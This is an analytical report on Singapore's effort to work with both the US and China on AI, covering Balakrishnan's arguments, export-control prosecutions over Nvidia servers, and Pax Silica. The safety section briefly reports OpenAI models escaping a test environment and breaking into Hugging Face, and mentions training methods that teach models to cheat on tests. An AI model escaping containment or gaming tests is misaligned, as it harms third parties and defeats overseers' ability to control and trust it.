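Technical standards are dividing along other lines. China has set aside the upper part of the 6 GHz radio band for mobile networks, and in 2025 Brazil, India and countries across the European Union signalled that they would do the same. The United States, Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have given the whole band to Wi-Fi. Makers of wireless equipment, including future factory robots, will have to design for both arrangements. Because several of America's allies favour China's approach, the pattern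 looks more like Balakrishnan's overlapping circles than two camps.

### Rudd's objection

Rudd accepted that Chinese AI was good but objected to how China had achieved it. He said China was building on an "unlevel playing field", with state-driven investment, low consumer spending at home and a reliance on exports that have flooded other economies. He called this unsustainable.

Balakrishnan replied that even if China removed every subsidy, direct or implicit, he thought it would keep its scientific and technological edge and the "hyper competition" among its companies. It was easy to "just blame it on subsidy", he said, but the West had better understand the other sources of China's advantage. He had already traced China's determination to its history, saying that it had missed the industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation as a result, and had no intention of missing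 the next one. He admitted that he was "projecting into China's motivations".

Rudd accepted that Chinese scientific brilliance was real, but said that subsidies also played a part. He said the resulting overcapacity had provoked American tariffs and might soon provoke European ones. Balakrishnan argued only that subsidies were not the full explanation. He also acknowledged that the world economy was badly unbalanced before AI, with China manufacturing for everyone and lending its surpluses back to the United States.

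His thought experiment leaves out the lasting effects of past subsidies. Removing subsidies today would not remove the factories, engineers and suppliers that earlier subsidies paid for, so any advantage that remained could still have come from state support. For example, Rhodium Group describes reported orders from Beijing that reserved at least 70% of Chinese telecom operators' 4G equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE, and more than 90% for 5G. The two companies later won about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 countries.

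For AI models, the evidence favours Balakrishnan. Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier while their industry spent a tenth as much on data centres as America's did, and subsidies cannot easily explain success with less money. Distillation explains some of that success, and it makes competition uneven in a different way. Rudd's objection is therefore strongest for hardware, where the two stacks are already separating.

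### The Siamese twins

Balakrishnan's most distinctive argument for keeping the stack together is about safety. He told McMaster that separating "these Siamese twins" would slow progress and also make it harder for the world to deal with the problems that such powerful technology will create.

He did not explain the second penalty in detail, but the reasoning is easy to infer. Similarly built systems tend to fail in the same ways. If a laboratory in California finds that a training method teaches models to cheat on tests, a laboratory in Beijing that uses the method needs to know. A safety test designed for one transformer will usually work on another. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point in July 2026, saying that when countries agree on how to test AI systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with technology" (as quoted in GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed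 to build global trust in an AI-driven era*).

A 2026 incident shows the practical value of access to the other side's technology. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to respond, but their safety rules blocked its requests, so it ran an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines to contain the attack (Rhodium Group).

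Shared foundations can also spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Mythos, an American model, can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, complained of "one-way transparency", meaning that America could see China's weaknesses but not the reverse. An open-weight model with the same abilities would remove that imbalance, but any criminal could also download and use it.

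The two penalties are also in tension. If a split slows progress, it gives governments more time to prepare, so someone worried mainly about safety might welcome it. Balakrishnan would probably answer that a split doesn't slow the dangerous part, because two rivals that fear each other have reason to cut corners and neither will tell the other what went wrong. That is plausible, but it means his safety argument depends more on trust between the two governments than on whether their engineers use the same methods.

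Balakrishnan's own Cold War example supports the same conclusion. In 2023 he recalled that Washington and Moscow had set up hotlines and negotiated limits on nuclear arms even though their technologies were separate. He worried that AI would make such arrangements harder to rely on. Drones in Ukraine already arrived in such numbers that no army could have a human control every shot. He also asked how much time a future president would have to decide on a nuclear response once AI was embedded in military systems, given that people think no faster than before. An agreement to keep humans in charge of that decision might give the president more time, but the two countries' use of the same transformers would not.

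### A UN convention on AI

On 26 September 2026, the day after he met Rudd, Balakrishnan made the safety argument at the UN General Assembly. He urged governments to keep every option open, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, sets out general principles, creates institutions and leaves detailed obligations for later agreements.

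Balakrishnan gave three reasons for international rules on AI: humans could lose control of autonomous systems, rogue actors could use AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and AI could cause widespread political and economic disruption. He wanted rigorous testing before developers deploy a system, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also suggested an international body to set common technical standards, citing the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency. He said every country should have a stake in the rules, including those without advanced models.

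Balakrishnan said it was "too late to call for a halt" because of the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake for companies. He compared AI rules to good brakes and traffic lights, which let people drive fast safely, and said drivers understand a traffic light the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore. The comparison is a little generous to regulators. Traffic lights work because police can punish drivers who ignore them, and no one can do that to a superpower. The atomic energy agency has physical material to inspect, but inspectors would find it much harder to check what a laboratory is training on its own computers.

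Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, made a similar call at the same session. That week Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that called for binding international oversight of the most advanced models. The declaration is firmer than Balakrishnan's proposal, which only asked governments to consider a convention. Member states would still have to agree to open negotiations, and the obstacle is the rivalry he wants to soften. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, published three weeks before his speech, argued that this rivalry had already stalled global rules on AI and that regional groups such as ASEAN were moving faster.

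Balakrishnan welcomed the discussion of AI between President Trump and President Xi, and when critics called the resulting guardrails thin, he replied, "You need to start somewhere" (IANS). The two countries make nearly all the leading models, so a convention that either one refused to join would cover little of what he fears. The law of the sea convention, one of the precedents he cited at the Asia Society, has operated since 1994 without the United States.

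## How Singapore tries to work with both sides

A UN convention on AI would take years to negotiate, and Singapore must decide before then which groups to join, whose chips to buy and whose export rules to respect. Interviewers and members of parliament have repeatedly asked Balakrishnan how it can make these decisions and still refuse to choose a side.

### The refusal under questioning

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan of Singapore* in June 2023, David Sanger of the New York Times said American officials were happy for Singapore to trade heavily with China, even in high technology. But he said they saw "no choice but to choose sides" in national security. Balakrishnan answered that both governments kept telling him they were not asking him to choose, and advised the audience to "take those statements for what they're worth".

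Balakrishnan did not contest the exception for security. Minutes earlier he had said that America would find no more "forward-leaning, reliable supporter and partner" in Southeast Asia than Singapore, and that Singapore had bought a dozen F-35 fighter jets. But AI chips have both civilian and military uses. If Washington treats them as security goods, the exception covers much of the technology on which Singapore wants to stay neutral. Balakrishnan expected civilian demand to far exceed military demand, so he wanted governments to protect their security without "completely gumming up" science and trade, but he did not say in that answer where to draw the line.

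Balakrishnan gave the fullest argument for the policy in parliament in February 2026 (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Speeches by MFA Political Office Holders during the Committee Of Supply Debate*, 2026). He said a small state could despair, shelter under one dominant power, or work out its own interests and act on them. He rejected the second course because it would make Singapore "a vassal state", and said that Singapore would lose its independence if it ever lost the ability to say no. He cited Singapore's criticism of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, American actions in Venezuela and American tariffs as examples of taking a stand. These concerned international law and trade, and none involved refusing a demand from Washington or Beijing over technology.

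In the same speech he admitted that "pressure has been, and will be, brought to bear on us", and that Singapore would sometimes suffer for its positions. Two months later he sounded more relaxed. When CNBC's Steve Sedgwick asked whether the two powers were increasing their pressure, he replied, "Not yet, for us" (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Fireside Chat with Steve Sedgwick*, 2026). Both statements can be true if he was describing that moment to CNBC and his whole decade as foreign minister to parliament. He also told Sedgwick, "We will be useful, but we will not be made use of."

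In July 2026 Balakrishnan told McMaster that neither side had so far forced Singapore to choose, then added, "At least that's what they tell us." He called refusing to choose a "survival technique". His qualifier, "for as long as we can do so", makes the policy depend on what the two powers will tolerate.

### Whose export rules apply

McMaster also asked about chips shipped through Singapore to China. Balakrishnan said that Singapore does not believe in export controls and that "it is not for us to implement American export controls". But he said it would stop companies from using Singapore or its good name to evade their duties in their "domestic jurisdictions". If China restricted critical minerals, Singapore would apply the same approach "in an even-handed way".

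Suppose a company in Singapore orders servers with restricted chips from an American manufacturer, which asks who will use them. If the buyer names a customer in China, US law requires the manufacturer to refuse unless it has a licence, and Singapore does not need to act. If the buyer falsely names itself as the user and then ships the servers to China, Singapore can prosecute it under Singapore law for deceiving its supplier. A comparable case involving China would be a trader who lies to a supplier there about who will receive the rare earths.

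Singapore can therefore say that it enforces only its own laws. But its prosecutions make American controls more effective, because buyers have most reason to lie when the truth would stop the sale. Its regulators have also urged companies and universities to understand and follow US export controls, according to *Threading the Needle*, a 2026 Belfer Center study by the political scientist Joseph Liow.

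Balakrishnan's wording clearly covers the Singapore branch of an American chipmaker. Its application to a Singaporean company with American chips is less clear, because the company's domestic jurisdiction is Singapore but Washington still claims the right to control the chips. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, promised action against companies that used deception to evade "export controls that it is subject to". Tan's wording is broader, but it does not settle who decides which foreign controls bind a Singaporean company.

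### The Nvidia server cases

Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, more than any country except the United States, according to the Straits Times article *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026). Most of the billings were for goods that never entered Singapore. Tan See Leng told parliament that products physically delivered to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

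After DeepSeek released a free AI tool in January 2025, American lawmakers singled out Singapore. They wanted strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud. Home affairs minister K. Shanmugam said the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip-off that did not come from any country. Singapore also had its own reason to act, since Tan See Leng had said access to leading-edge technology was in the national interest.

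Three of the accused were executives of the Aperia Group. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Companies in Singapore then exported Dell and Super Micro servers to Malaysia. The authorities said these servers most likely contained items under US export control. A fourth defendant allegedly made false statements to Super Micro for another company, Luxuriate Your Life. In July 2026, Singapore also charged Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia companies with false representation.

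Alkhatib (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that Aperia's former chief executive faces 11 charges and allegedly spent more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds on a house. Police have barred the sale of a bungalow valued at about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

On 13 November 2026 a fifth defendant appeared in court on 41 charges, accused of consenting to money laundering by two companies in which he was a key officer, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both. By then Singapore had charged five people and six companies, and the allegations remained unproven. The authorities have also investigated a former controller of Megaspeed, a Singapore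 cloud computing company, over possible offences.

These cases are good evidence that Singapore enforces Balakrishnan's rule when the technology is American, though a critic in Washington could point out that the alleged deception lasted 15 months. They do not test his promise to be even-handed, as a prosecution for deceiving a Chinese minerals supplier would.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

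Pax Silica is a US-led grouping that coordinates supply chains for AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. At its first summit, in Washington in December 2025, Singapore signed a declaration with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to sign (Ang, 2025, *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*). Asia Times reported that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing.

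Louis Chua, an MP from the opposition Workers' Party, asked in January 2026 what Singapore was contributing, which companies were involved and what the targets were. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information stressed in its reply, *MDDI's response to PQ on Singapore's Involvement in the Pax Silica Summit* (2026), that the declaration was non-binding. It named the civil servant who had represented Singapore and mentioned opportunities in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, but did not identify any contribution, company or target.

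American officials seem to take the signature more seriously. CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (August 2026) quoted a draft US letter that described signing as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". A month earlier, Balakrishnan had told McMaster that neither side had forced Singapore to choose. The letter shows that some officials in Washington wanted to demand a choice, although it was still a draft.

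Singapore went further in November 2026, when it signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea and the UAE. The initiative aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The signatories agreed to treat protecting supply chains as a "shared endeavour" (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

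Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August, according to the think tank ITIF (2026), so the ten countries that signed in San Francisco are a smaller group within it. Singapore is again the only Southeast Asian country among them. A shared effort against unauthorised transfers comes close to implementing American export controls, which Balakrishnan said was not Singapore's task. How close depends on what the working groups ask of their members.

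China has started its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it there on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Pakistan and two of Singapore's ASEAN partners, Indonesia and Laos (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brazil and ten African countries also signed (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026).

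Singapore was not a founder but has been invited to join. On 9 September 2026 the digital development minister told parliament that the government would consider the invitation "alongside our broader engagements with China" and other AI initiatives. ASEAN had no position on either grouping. *MDDI's Response to PQ on Singapore's Position* (2026), the answer as published by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, called one-to-one comparisons between initiatives "less meaningful" than the overall relationship with each partner. The minister noted that Singapore holds a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China.

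The two memberships are different commitments, since signing a non-binding declaration is easier than joining an organisation founded by treaty. But Singapore has signed two American-led declarations and, as of September, had left the Chinese invitation open. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain. Anyone who accepts that description will see Singapore's signature as choosing a side, however Singapore describes it.

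### Using technology from both countries

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong restated the policy in Beijing on 21 November 2026, days after the San Francisco signing. He said Singapore wanted to be a place where companies could test and deploy American, Chinese and other technology (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide run self-driving trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to launch a service there in 2028.

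Wong also accepted that some split may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas, and hoped that countries would remain free to mix technologies elsewhere. This goal is narrower than Balakrishnan's single shared stack and easier to achieve, because two fleets of self-driving cars can use the same roads even if they run on different chips.

Huawei bid to supply Singapore's main 5G phone network, but in 2020 the contracts went to Ericsson and Nokia. Singapore made this choice without deciding to take sides. It never banned Huawei, which still supplies cloud technology and other network equipment there. Liow attributes the outcome to the risk that further American rules could cripple Huawei and bring down the whole system. On that account, Washington's ability to act against a supplier was enough to influence Singapore's decision.

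Rules and standards leave more room for compromise. Singapore's media and technology regulator and a Chinese government research academy have mapped which requirements in their AI governance frameworks correspond. Singapore has also mapped its AI testing framework against the American government's framework for managing AI risk. The frameworks remain separate, but a company that has documented how it tests a model for one market may be able to reuse some of that work in another.

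The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement applies the same idea to Southeast Asia. The negotiations cover electronic payments, digital identity, electronic invoices and cross-border data flows. With common formats, a buyer's accounting software in Singapore could read an invoice from a seller in Vietnam without anyone retyping it, whether the data travelled through Huawei or Ericsson equipment. The agreement would make business services compatible but would not change the division in chips. Balakrishnan told parliament in February 2026 that ASEAN had "substantially concluded" it in 2025 and hoped to finalise it in 2026. It can take effect only after governments sign and ratify a final text.

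### Manus and pressure from Beijing

Like the United States, China claims authority over companies in Singapore. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved there from China in 2025, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry then said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment.

In July 2026 McMaster asked Balakrishnan about threats to Singapore's sovereignty from both powers and suggested Manus as an example. Balakrishnan began, "Let me deal with America first", and spoke about American investment and military presence. The conversation moved on to AI and energy before he reached China or Manus. He had a chance to say how Singapore sees the Manus case and did not, but little can be inferred from one unfinished answer.

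If companies in Singapore must honour duties they owe at home, as Balakrishnan's export rule requires, Beijing can argue that Manus still had to comply with China's technology rules after moving to Singapore. Accepting that argument would be even-handed, but it would make Singapore less attractive to Chinese founders who move there partly to do business with Americans.

Beijing has put pressure on Singapore before. In November 2016 China impounded Singaporean military vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan, citing customs violations. According to Liow, many people saw the seizure as a response to Singapore's public support for international law after a tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea.

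### How long the refusal can last

When McMaster presented the choice as one between sovereignty and servitude, he admitted that recent American rhetoric about Greenland and the Panama Canal had disappointed him. Balakrishnan's February speech contains a stronger reply than the one he gave in the interview. In the speech, he argued that relying on one power for protection is itself a form of servitude. That goes too far as a general rule, because Japan and Australia are American allies and still run their own affairs. But both are much larger than Singapore and can disagree with their protector at less risk.

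Politicians in Singapore have also questioned whether the policy can last. In February, five MPs asked how Singapore could keep the trust of both powers while they compete over security, supply chains and technology. Balakrishnan called this "a tough question". He said Singapore would work with each country where their interests coincided and say no where they did not. He added that it comes under less pressure when both know it will hold its ground. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, was less confident in 2018, when he said that "circumstances may come when ASEAN may have to choose" and hoped this would not happen soon.

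In his study, Liow judges that Singapore has avoided the risks of the rivalry, "at least so far", but reports growing concern that its room for manoeuvre is shrinking. His assessment is sympathetic, and he refers to Singapore as "us". He argues that if Singapore makes itself useful to both powers, neither will want to make it choose. But usefulness can also give them a reason to force a choice, because the more valuable a chip hub is, the more each power gains by denying it to the other. The draft American letter suggests that some officials in Washington already think this way.

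Liow also warns that a power that forces small states to align with it may drive them towards its rival. Singapore would find it hard to turn away from the United States, because its air force is buying American fighters and its government and major companies use Nvidia's products.
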